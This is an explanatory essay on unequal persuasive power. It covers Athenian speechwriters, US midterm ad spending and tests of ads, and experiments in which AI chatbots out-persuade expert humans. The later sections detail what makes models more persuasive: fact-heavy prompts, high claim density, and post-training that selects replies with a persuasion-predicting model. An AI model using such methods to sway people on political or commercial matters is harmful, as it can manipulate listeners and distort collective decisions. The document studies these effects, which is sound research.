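# Unequal Power to Persuade in the Age of AI: Who Holds It, What AI Changes, and What Fair Access Would Require

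## Persuasive ability as an unequally held resource

To persuade people is to change their attitudes, beliefs or actions by talking or writing to them. Campaigners, advertisers, lawyers, charities and parents all do it. The ability to persuade is a resource, like land or money, and some people have far more of it than others because they argue better, have better tools, reach more people or can pay for help. This inequality matters most when the audience will decide something for everybody, such as who governs or what the law permits. The subject has become more pressing since *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans in written conversation.

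### Persuasion and its neighbours

Suppose Ruth wants her neighbour to vote against a new road. She could get his vote in several ways, but only some would be persuasion. If she shows him the traffic forecast and the cost and leaves him to judge, she is persuading him. If she tells him, falsely, that the road will run through his garden, she is manipulating him. If she offers to mind his children on Fridays in return for his vote, she is bargaining, which changes what he gets for his vote but not his opinion of the road. If she threatens to report his illegal extension unless he votes her way, she is using coercion, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions.

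Persuasion is hard to distinguish from manipulation. Simon's *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as avoiding that process by deceiving them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses a similar test, under which rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the listener's scrutiny. Philosophers have not agreed on a sharper distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts their accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. Each family has trouble with some ordinary cases. Defining manipulation as hidden influence, for example, excludes nagging and guilt trips, which people notice.

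For arguments between strangers, the most useful definition of manipulation is probably Claudia Mills's, cited in the encyclopedia, in which a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Under this definition, choosing which true facts to mention is still persuasion as long as the speaker doesn't know that the choice gives a false picture. This leaves a grey area in which advocates do much of their work.

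Some writers define persuasion much more broadly. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, includes deception, the hijacking of attention and even the invention of new ideologies. By that definition, Linch places current AI somewhere between the median human and the median professional, while accepting that it beats professionals in narrow experiments. People who agree on all the evidence can still disagree about how persuasive AI is because they define persuasion differently.

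Honest persuasion is a form of power, and *Manipulation in politics* (Noggle, 2021) lists it as one alongside manipulation, coercion and physical force. Unequal persuasive ability can therefore be a political problem even when nobody lies.

### Skill, tools, reach and money

Persuasive capacity is how much an actor can change what an audience believes or does by communicating with it. It depends on four things: skill at arguing, tools that help compose or deliver the argument, reach (the number of people the actor can get to see, hear or answer a message), and money, which buys more of the other three. Capacity is defined by the size of the change, regardless of the quality of the reasons, so an actor can use the same capacity honestly or dishonestly.

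Ruth has an opponent, Daniel, who wants the road. They are equally persuasive, and each wins over one in twenty undecided voters in a fifteen-minute conversation. Ruth has a job and manages ten conversations a week, so in the four weeks before the vote she talks to 40 people and wins over two. Daniel has £10,000 from a donor and hires canvassers at £10 a conversation. They are slightly less persuasive than he is, winning over one voter in twenty-five, but they hold 1,000 conversations and win over 40. Daniel is no more skilled than Ruth, but he can win over twenty times as many voters.

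Ruth and Daniel could both buy a program that lets one person carry on five written conversations at once. With it, Ruth could hold 200 in the month and win ten voters without arguing any better. But she has only 60 phone numbers, so she would stop at 60 conversations and three voters. The ingredients multiply more than they add, so a shortage of one can waste a surplus of another.

### Why more for everyone may help no one

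Suppose next that Ruth finds a donor as generous as Daniel's. She hires canvassers of the same quality and also wins 40 voters. The two campaigns have now spent £20,000 between them, and their gains cancel out.

Goods like this are positional. The philosopher Devon Cass credits the original discussion of them to Fred Hirsch. In *More on Positional Goods*, Harry Brighouse (2004) gives the definition that he and Adam Swift use: a good is positional when its absolute value to those who have it depends on their place in its distribution. A place near the front of a queue is an example. *Priority and Position* points out that the only way to make the smaller shares of such a good worth more is to reduce the larger ones. Economic growth can make a poor household better off even as the rich get richer, but giving both sides of a referendum a better persuasion tool does nothing comparable for the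 weaker side.

Much persuasion is competitive. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that rival campaigners often target the same audiences, and that in a close election the campaign that shifts opinion most effectively can win. But the value of persuasive ability depends only partly on having more of it than others. A doctor can talk a patient out of smoking without having to outdo another doctor. A group that nobody has ever heard gains when people first hear it, even if its opponents are still heard more.

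A voter who has heard Ruth's canvasser on the cost and Daniel's on the traffic may know much more about the road, even if the two arguments cancel out and leave her opinion of it unchanged. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, the benefit depends on how accurate the persuader is compared with what people would otherwise have heard, and on whether they can absorb a rapid stream of claims at all. An arms race between two careful campaigns is expensive but educates voters, whereas one between two careless campaigns may leave them worse off than if they had heard from neither.

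### Unequal in what, among whom, and at whose cost

Complaints about unequal persuasion often run together three questions.

Persuasive power can be unequal in capacity, opportunity or outcome. Two people, Ruth and Daniel, have equal capacity if they could shift the same audience equally far. They have equal opportunity if both could have acquired that capacity on the same terms, even if only Daniel made the effort. They have equal outcomes if they win over the same number of voters, but hardly anyone should want to guarantee that, because a good argument would then do no better than a bad one. A rule that gives everybody the same tool at the same price equalises an opportunity but may leave capacity as unequal as before.

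Another question is whose persuasive power is being compared. Two parties can be evenly matched while citizens who agree with neither have almost no voice. AI adds another group, the suppliers, who build or control the models rather than use them to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues note that suppliers could gain influence even if every user had equal access, for instance by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

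It also matters whether the loss falls on rival speakers, who can be drowned out, or on listeners, who may hear only one side or hear things that are false. Either group can lose without the other losing. If Daniel floods the town with accurate leaflets, he hurts Ruth's campaign but informs the voters. If both of them lie on equal budgets, the whole town has a complaint against them, even though neither has one against the other.

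### The Athenian precedent

The problem is about as old as democracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sophists* (2011) explains that the growth of participatory government in the fifth century BCE, above all in Athens, created a demand for success in political and courtroom speaking. Travelling teachers called sophists met that demand. *Sophists* (Kahn, 1998) reports that they earned very large sums and that their most important subject was rhetoric, the art of influencing assemblies and law courts.

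Some sophists seem to have sold their teaching at more than one price. In Plato's *Cratylus* (1926 translation), Socrates regrets that he has heard only Prodicus's one-drachma course, since the fifty-drachma course would have given him a complete education in the correctness of names (not in oratory). Such stories call for some caution, because *Wisdom for Sale?* argues that the close link between sophists and money is largely a product of Plato's hostility. Against that link, it cites Plato's rival Isocrates, who remarked that Gorgias, in his view the most successful sophist, left only a thousand gold coins.

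The courts give firmer evidence, and a more instructive case, because the Athenians tried to make the contest fair. Litigants were expected to deliver their own speeches, and a water clock gave each a fixed time, according to Bers and Lanni (2003) in *An Introduction to the Athenian Legal System*. Adamidis adds in *Solon the Lawgiver* that the two sides had equal time and that Athens forbade pay for advocates. But a litigant with money could buy a speech from a *logographos*, or professional speechwriter, memorize it and recite it as his own. Bers and Lanni note that speakers never mentioned their speechwriters, generally pretended to be improvising, and often boasted of their inexperience.

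Athens gave both sides of a case almost equal reach, with the same jury and the same speaking time, measured by water clock, but a litigant could privately pay a skilled writer for his speech. Nobody can now say how much a bought speech improved his chances, because the Athenians did not regularly record verdicts and their juries gave no reasons. Adamidis, writing about modern adversarial courts, takes it as a matter of logic that the better-represented party will have the better chance.

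### How researchers measure persuasion

Modern researchers can do better by running experiments. In the attitude studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants rated their agreement with a policy statement by answering three questions, which were averaged into a score from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them either to a written conversation with a persuader or to a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. Afterward, everyone rated the statement again. The persuasive effect is the average shift among people who talked with a persuader, minus the average shift in the control group.

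Suppose both groups start at an average of 40, and afterwards the people who talked to a persuader average 51 while the control group averages 42. People's answers drift a little when they are asked twice, so the persuader's effect is the first group's 11-point rise minus the control group's 2-point rise, or 9 points. Participants were assigned to the groups at random, so with enough of them there is no other systematic difference that could explain the gap.

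By this measure, skill is unequal. Hackenburg and colleagues found that ordinary people recruited online shifted their listeners by 4.7 points, the top performers in a four-round persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. Each figure has a margin of error. For the ordinary people, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, ran from 3.3 to 6.1. The debaters were thus not quite twice as effective as the ordinary people, a small difference compared with the factor of twenty that Daniel got from his donor in the invented case of the road.

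Researchers usually call these units percentage points, a term that can be misread. An effect of 9 percentage points means a shift of nine steps on a hundred-step scale, not that nine people in a hundred changed sides. Simon compares a shift of about 10 points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer, talking to the barman, and leaving lukewarm about beer but still preferring white wine.

An average shift on the scale doesn't show how many votes changed. If ten voters who are firmly against the new road all move from 20 to 29, the effect is 9 points, but all ten still vote no. If ten others start at 48, the same 9 points moves them all past the middle. The average shift is the same in both cases, so one also has to know where people started. Even when opinions change, behaviour may not. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated,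 which is why they measured donations of real money separately.

### A few terms from AI

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text itself, so it can hold a written conversation. Anyone who can write can steer it by prompting, which means giving it instructions in ordinary words, such as "argue for the road", "stick to facts" or "keep it short".

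Post-training is further training of a finished model for a particular aim, here persuasion, and it changes the model itself. It takes data, computing power and expertise, so it is much less evenly available than prompting. Simon describes a study of 19 models and more than 42,000 participants in Britain in which bigger models were more persuasive, but post-training for persuasion made more difference than size did.

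Suppliers commonly offer a small model that is cheap or free and a large one that costs more, and they may keep their strongest model to themselves. Most also keep the model's files on their own computers and answer the prompts customers send in, so they can refuse a request or close an account. Anyone can download, run and alter the files of an open-weight model (the "weights" are the numbers set by training). A campaign that downloads one can post-train it for persuasion without asking anyone's permission, and the company that made it cannot switch that copy off.

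## How unequal political advertising already is

Unequal persuasion is best documented in American elections, because campaigns there spend billions of dollars on advertising and several organisations track the spending. AI-made ads were a small part of the advertising in the November 2026 midterms, so the rest shows how unequal political advertising was before AI played much of a role.

### Who paid for the 2026 midterms

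The best public figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a group of political scientists who track political ads on television and online. On 29 October, five days before the vote, its *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put ad spending for the election cycle above $7 billion. In August, Greenwood's *5 Ad Buys Worth Watching This Cycle* (2026) had cited a projection of $11.6 billion for the whole cycle.

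In races for Congress, most of this money came from outside groups, which advertise for or against a candidate without belonging to the campaign. The best known are super PACs, which may raise unlimited sums as long as they spend them independently of the candidate. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Nearly 30 percent of ad spending to-date is via streaming* reports that groups had paid for $314 million of the $508 million spent on Senate ads by mid-May, almost 62%. An earlier release, *Groups account for over 60 percent of spending*, put their share in House races at almost 65%. Candidates for governor relied more on their own campaign funds.

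By October the groups' share in some states was higher still. The Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) gives these figures for the four most expensive Senate races between 28 September and 11 October, in millions of dollars:

| Race | Total | Democratic candidate | Republican candidate | Outside groups | Groups' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 100.17 | 6.88 | 0.01 | 82.38 | 82.2% |
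| Texas | 96.27 | 16.57 | 0.67 | 74.08 | 76.9% |
| Michigan | 49.56 | 6.11 | 0.73 | 35.68 | 72% |
| Iowa | 41.82 | 4.10 | 2.48 | 30.61 | 73.2% |

(The rows don't add up to the totals, probably because parties spent money too.)

Ohio's Republican candidate spent about $10,000 on ads in those two weeks. Yet 62% of the $100 million spent in the race favoured the Republican side, so others paid for nearly all the advertising supporting that candidate. Spending in Michigan was almost even between the parties, with 49% of it pro-Democratic, but groups paid for 72% of it. A Michigan resident without a few million dollars to spend had little say in what either side's ads argued.

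The groups, in turn, can depend on very few people. MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting President Trump, raised $200 million in the eight months after the 2024 election. Almost all of it came from donors of $1 million or more, according to the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, so there can't have been many more than 200 such donors. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) reports that one candidate's spending on his own campaign, Tom Steyer's, dominated the advertising for governor of California.

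This pattern predates 2026. Michigan Public (2024) listed the ten largest ad spenders of the 2024 elections, which together spent about $2.8 billion. Six of the ten were outside groups, which accounted for more than 60% of the money.

Voters' exposure to political ads was also uneven. Advertisers spent $100 million on Ohio's Senate race and $1.71 million on Minnesota's, although polls showed a tight contest there too. Ohioans heard far more from both sides than Minnesotans did.

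### Outside groups pay more per spot

An outside group's dollar buys less television advertising than a candidate's. In the 60 days before an election, candidates have a legal right to the lowest rate a station charges for a given kind of slot. Michael Franz, a director of the Wesleyan Media Project, explained in the project's *Democrats Hold Slight Lead in Senate Advertising* that groups have no such right and pay whatever the station can get.

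In 2026 this mattered because Republicans relied more heavily on outside groups. Nir (2026), in *Why the GOP's spending advantage is nowhere near as big*, used data from the ad-tracking company AdImpact to compare spending with airings in nine competitive Senate races up to the end of September. Republicans had spent $563 million and Democrats $375 million, a split of 60 to 40. But Republican ads had run about 290,000 times and Democratic ads about 250,000 times, a split of only 54 to 46. That works out to about $1,940 per Republican airing and $1,500 per Democratic one. These figures are rough because the spending may include ads that weren't on broadcast television, but Republicans clearly paid more per airing. Scher (2026), in *The Republican Plan to Buy the Election Got Too Expensive*, blames the party's shrinking advantage on its dependence on super PACs.

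The difference was larger in the 2024 presidential race. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Trump and Harris Even in TV Ad Spots This Past Week* (2024) shows that, on the Republican side, candidates ran about 358,000 spots for $201 million and groups ran about 273,000 for $459 million. Candidates therefore paid about $560 a spot and groups about $1,680. The legal discount may not explain the whole gap, because the groups may also have bought more expensive times and places.

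The discount therefore offsets only a small part of the advantage held by very large donors, who can give unlimited amounts to a super PAC but only limited amounts to a candidate. In the two weeks covered by the table above, Republicans still had 146,000 broadcast spots in Senate races to the Democrats' 122,000.

### What the money buys

How much this inequality matters depends on how many votes an ad changes. Researchers have measured this in several ways, and their results seem at first to disagree.

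Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022), in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, studied elections from 2000 to 2018 for offices from president down to state treasurer. Campaigns advertise most where they expect a close race, so a simple comparison of heavily and lightly advertised places would mislead. The researchers therefore followed the same places over time to see whether the vote shifted with the balance of advertising. They also compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of television market borders. These counties may be much alike, but their residents see different numbers of political ads because their television comes from different cities, for reasons that have little to do with the residents themselves.

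With both methods, the side that advertised more gained votes. The effects were much larger in contests for lower offices than in presidential elections.

*Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018) used a similar border comparison for the presidential elections of 2004 to 2012. It estimated that increasing a party's advertising lead by one standard deviation, roughly how much the lead typically varied from place to place, widened the party's lead in votes by about half a percentage point. Sides and colleagues found that ads mainly changed people's minds, whereas Spenkuch and Toniatti found that ads changed which party's supporters turned out. Both effects count towards persuasive capacity.

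In some field experiments, a real campaign contacts a random selection of voters and leaves others alone. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 such experiments and added nine of their own. Their best estimate of the average effect of this contact on whom people vote for in a general election was zero.

They found two exceptions. Contact worked when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding the voters who might care. It also seemed to work when campaigns contacted voters long before election day and measured the result immediately, but the effect faded. Campaign contact worked better in primaries and referendums, where voters can't simply follow their party.

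Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested the effects of 49 individual political ads in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. Nearly every week during the 2016 presidential campaign, they showed current ads to a random part of a survey sample, while a control group watched a car insurance ad. The average political ad moved a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Its effect on voting intentions was about 0.7 percentage points, too small to tell apart from zero. The effects were small regardless of context, message, sender or receiver. Attack ads did about as well as positive ones, and ads from groups did about as well as ads from candidates.

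On the 0-to-100 scale used by Hackenburg and colleagues, 0.05 of a point on a five-point scale would be a little over 1 point, while untrained people shifted opinions by 4.7 points in a written conversation. The comparison is unfair to the ads because most Americans had firm opinions of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton by 2016, and people are easier to persuade on a policy they have hardly thought about.

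### Small effects and close races

The findings of zero and of half a point conflict less than they seem to, because an effect of half a percentage point is very hard to detect in an experiment. By a standard rule of thumb, researchers would need about 160,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it, unless they had other data that predicted people's votes well. Pooling many experiments helps, but most of those Kalla and Broockman pooled tested letters, phone calls and doorstep visits, and only a handful tested television or online ads.

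Field experiments also measure the effect of one more contact on top of what both campaigns are already doing. A tenth leaflet is unlikely to sway a voter who has already had nine. We can learn little from these experiments about what would happen to a candidate who could afford no leaflets while the opponent sent nine. The border studies are more relevant to that question because they measure the effect of one side advertising more than the other.

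Half a point can also be enough to change who wins. Take a district where 200,000 people vote and a candidate loses by 1,000 votes. If a better-funded campaign had moved 600 people, or 0.3% of voters, from one candidate to the other, the margin would have changed by 1,200 and the loser would have won. In a district that one party wins by 20,000 votes, the same campaign would not have changed the result. Advertising is therefore generally a poor way to buy elections, but it can decide a close one. Big donors can follow the polls and move their money to close races. In Kansas, Senate ad spending rose from $12 million in early October to $34 million in the last two weeks that the Wesleyan Media Project counted.

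Political spending should also have more effect where voters know little. In a general election for Senate, voters can learn most of what they want to know about a candidate from the party label, but the label is no help in a primary, where everyone on the ballot belongs to the same party. In June 2026, a Democratic primary for one House seat in New York City drew more than $29 million from AI and technology groups, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). Some of the groups supported Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who wanted stricter rules for the AI industry, and others opposed him. Some of the spending must have cancelled out, but the research suggests that a primary for a single seat is close to the ideal place to spend money on persuasion.

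A related problem arose in Maine, where Democrats had to replace their Senate nominee in late July. They chose Troy Jackson, a former state legislative leader who was less well known than the five-term incumbent, Susan Collins. By early September, Collins and her allies had spent almost $80 million, while Jackson's side had spent or reserved close to $45 million (Fortune, 2026). Jackson had fewer ads, though he probably had more to gain from each one, because an ad could tell voters who he was.

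Diminishing returns are the strongest reason to doubt that this inequality matters much. If the fiftieth viewing of an ad does almost nothing, a campaign with twice as much money isn't twice as persuasive, and a poorer campaign needs only enough money for voters to hear it. That seems right for a Senate race with $50 million on each side. But it doesn't apply to a candidate for a lower office who can't afford television at all, and Sides and colleagues found the largest effects in races for lower offices.

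### What it is worth to test an ad

Rich campaigns can also find out which of their ads work. They test several versions on survey respondents in a randomised experiment and then spend the advertising budget on the one that does best.

For *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman, Coppock and colleagues (2024) obtained the complete archive of tests that American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 on one commercial platform, Swayable. It held 146 experiments on 617 ads by 51 campaigns, with more than 500,000 respondents. Completeness matters because campaigns and researchers tend to talk about the tests that worked. The differences between ads were small but large enough to be worth knowing. Common theories of what makes a good political ad did little to predict which ads worked better, and a rule that held in one election might fail in another, so experience and good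 judgment are a poor substitute for testing.

To illustrate the value of testing ads, suppose a campaign's ads win over 1 viewer in 100 on average, with a standard deviation between ads of half that. If the campaign picks one of five ads at random, it can expect to win over 1 viewer in 100. If it can identify the best of the five, it can expect nearly 1.6 in 100, and with twenty ads, about 1.9. Real tests are noisy, so campaigns would sometimes pick the wrong ad and the average gains would be smaller.

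A Senate campaign with a $10 million advertising budget would win 20,000 votes with an average ad and another 11,600 with the best of five. A city council campaign with $20,000 would win 40 votes with an average ad and another 23 with the best one. If testing the five ads to find the best one costs $20,000, the test would be well worth it for the Senate campaign but would take the council campaign's entire budget.

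Testing an ad costs about the same for everyone, but the test is worth more to those who will show the ad to more people. This is why Hewitt and colleagues conclude that experiments can compound the influence of money. Testing gives a small advantage in skill, which would otherwise be spread more or less by luck, mainly to those who already reach large audiences.

### Whether cheaper advertising let poorer candidates in

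Online advertising seemed likely to reduce this inequality. A television spot is expensive to make and airs across a whole television market, so a candidate for a state legislature may pay to reach a million people when only a small fraction of them live in the district. An online ad can be a photograph and two sentences, and the candidate can aim it at a few postcodes for $100.

Fowler, Franz, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Political Advertising Online and Offline*, tested the promise on the 2018 elections by matching Facebook's public library of political ads with television records for all federal, statewide and state legislative candidates. Many more candidates advertised on Facebook than on television, and the difference was greatest in races for lower offices. Among candidates who used both, the Facebook ads began earlier and attacked opponents less, but they were more partisan and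 said less about issues.

So a cheaper medium did let in candidates whom the old one had kept out, but it didn't necessarily make the contest more equal, because rich candidates could use it too. The Brennan Center's *Online Ad Spending in 2024 Election Totaled at Least $1.9 Billion* (2025) reports that political advertisers spent at least that amount on four large online platforms in the 2024 elections. A candidate with $500 gained a way to reach some voters, which is worth having even though the same platforms gave a candidate with $50 million another place to outspend everyone.

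### AI-made advertisements in 2026

AI could make ads cheaper again, this time by cutting production costs. The Wesleyan Media Project found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in 2024. For the new cycle, it had found 33 ads and $19.7 million of spending by May 2026, and 164 ads and nearly $80 million by early September. By mid-October the count was 220 ads and more than $137 million, according to *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026). After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported a total more than 3,000 times that of 2024, but still less than 3% of the $7 billion spent on all ads.

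These totals estimate what sponsors paid to show the ads, which may have cost very little to make. In mid-October the average was more than $600,000 per ad. Most of the money behind AI-made ads therefore went to airtime, as in ordinary advertising, and came from sponsors who already had it.

The totals also leave out a good deal. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) identified AI-made ads through news reports, disclaimers and visuals that seemed artificial. This method detects a fabricated video of an opponent much more easily than a script that a consultant drafted with a language model and an actor read. It doesn't cover other uses of AI in campaigns, such as programs that canvass voters by text message.

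By mid-October, Republican advertisers had paid for 81% of the 220 AI-assisted ads the researchers found, and Democrats for 12%. Republicans accounted for 88% of the spending, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026). By Deck's count after the election, Republican-affiliated groups sponsored 90% of the ads. If Democrats used AI mostly in ways that viewers can't see, the real difference between the parties was smaller.

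This large difference comes mostly from Democrats' choices rather than unequal access to a powerful tool. Nothing suggests that they lacked the software, money or skill to make such videos. They largely avoided fabricated attack videos because they were betting that voters would punish them, according to Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026). They had some grounds for the bet. Greenwood cites a poll in which 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said. Habit may also have contributed, since more Republicans than Democrats in a survey of political consultants reported using AI every day.

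The right remedy depends on why a party doesn't use a tool. If it can't get the tool, an obvious remedy is to provide it. That doesn't help a party that has the tool but thinks using it would be wrong or unwise. If that party has a complaint, it is that its opponents gain by deceiving people, and it would want a rule against the deception.

Unequal access is easier to see between rich and poor candidates than between the two parties. A candidate for county office can now make a convincing ad, or twenty versions of it, in an afternoon. A few years ago, that would have required a production company. But testing the versions and showing the best one to voters still cost money.

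## How far AI raises the power of a single conversation

Campaigns can now make ads cheaply, but an ad can't answer a viewer's objections. Campaigns pay canvassers because they can answer objections in conversation, which AI systems can also do. In experiments in 2025 and 2026, a written conversation with an AI system changed opinions more than a campaign ad did, and more than a written conversation with an expert human.

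### AI against expert humans

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 written conversations. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. Three of the experiments concerned ten British policy proposals. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok models.

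The researchers worked to find and motivate good human persuaders. Besides ordinary people recruited online, they used the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which policies everyone would argue about. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations.

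Every group except the ordinary people competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, which was larger the closer they came to matching the AI.

| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
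| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours' paid research, 1.5 hours' practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | About 6 weeks' notice, 16 hours' paid preparation, 7 hours' practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI shifted opinions by about 13 points. Debaters with an average of nine years' experience beat ordinary people by 3.6 points, and the AI beat the debaters by 4.6.

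Averages like these could hide a few people who were more persuasive than the AI, so the researchers estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two experiments. They adjusted each estimate towards the average for that person's group, to avoid mistaking luck in who was listening for skill. The best individual, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI. Without the adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance.

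The AI led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% in the human groups. So the AI's larger average shift didn't come only from firm opponents becoming slightly less firm.

Forty-three of the debaters then returned to learn from the AI in two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could talk to the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their past conversations had moved the listener. They could also pick any point in those conversations and see what the AI would have written there.

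After the coaching, their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, too little to distinguish from chance. They trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 after it. (The lead of 4.6 in the table uses the AI's average over three experiments.) A year of practice might do more than eight hours, but these people learn to argue for sport, and they had money at stake and the AI's own replies in front of them.

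### Donations of real money

The fourth experiment measured behaviour instead of opinions. After their conversation, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

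The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. More people donated after talking to the AI than after talking to a canvasser, and those who donated gave more. People also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to.

Giving away part of a £1 windfall is much easier than signing up to give £10 a month. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that humans may do better in person, where rapport may matter more. Still, the canvassers were raising money for a cause their firm knew well, and they lost by a wide margin.

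AI can influence shopping too. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose among five books, and 20% would have picked a sponsored one by chance. The actual share ranged from 22% to 61% across five versions of the experiment, so the result depended heavily on the setup.

### More words and more claims

The AI's most obvious advantage was throughput, the rate at which a persuader can produce text. An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second.

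To test how much throughput mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a slowed AI to their second experiment. They made it wait about 92 seconds before each reply and adjusted its instructions daily until its messages averaged about the same length as a debater's. The slowed AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The full-speed AI beat the slowed one by 4.2 points, although conversations with each lasted about the same number of exchanges.

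The extra words contained many more claims. Claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation, was about 37 for the full-speed AI and about 12 for the slowed one. The full-speed AI made a claim about every 23 seconds over 14 minutes. Slowing the AI lowered people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, but lowered their ratings of how understood they felt by only about 7.

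Differences in claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The researchers used a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling counts the same, so going from 5 claims to 10 should add about as much persuasive effect as going from 20 to 40. After adjusting for the number of claims, they found no clear difference in persuasive effect between humans and AI.

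Human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

Nobody knows yet why an AI is more persuasive when it makes more claims. Each claim may add a little. A long list may also be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about, which would do the listener some good. Or listeners may change their minds for a poor reason, taking the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong.

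The explanation also has some gaps. The researchers slowed the AI's replies and shortened them at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. The coaching figures imply that coached debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation, yet they did as well as a slowed AI that made 12, so each of their claims seems to have been more persuasive on average. The chat software held the humans back because they couldn't paste in text or type while waiting for an answer. A canvasser with a file of prepared paragraphs might close part of the gap.

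The AI's success probably doesn't depend on people deferring to machines. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes another experiment in which an AI's arguments made people doubt conspiracy theories even when they thought the chatbot was a human expert. However, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT changed fewer minds when people thought it was politically biased.

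### What makes one model more persuasive than another

A larger study had already pointed to facts as an important part of AI persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in Britain talk to one of 19 models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. The researchers varied the size of the model, its post-training, its instructions and what it knew about the listener. They found these average gains:

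| Change | Gain (points) | Effect without it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Post-training for persuasion, open-weight models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Post-training for persuasion, suppliers' closed models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Instructions to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The researchers tried two kinds of post-training. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added almost nothing to its persuasiveness. The method that worked used a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model selected the one with the highest predicted effect.

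Post-training made models up to 51% more persuasive. It raised a small open-weight model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Suppliers' models gained less, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for choosing among them to help much.

However, suppliers' own post-training made a large difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. *Levers* estimates that training a model with a hundred times more computing power would add only 3.2 points.

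Prompting took far less effort. The researchers tried eight sets of instructions, and the one that told the model to supply facts and evidence was 27% more persuasive than a basic prompt, "Be as persuasive as you can." Some well-known techniques did worse than the basic prompt, including moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's experiences without judging them.

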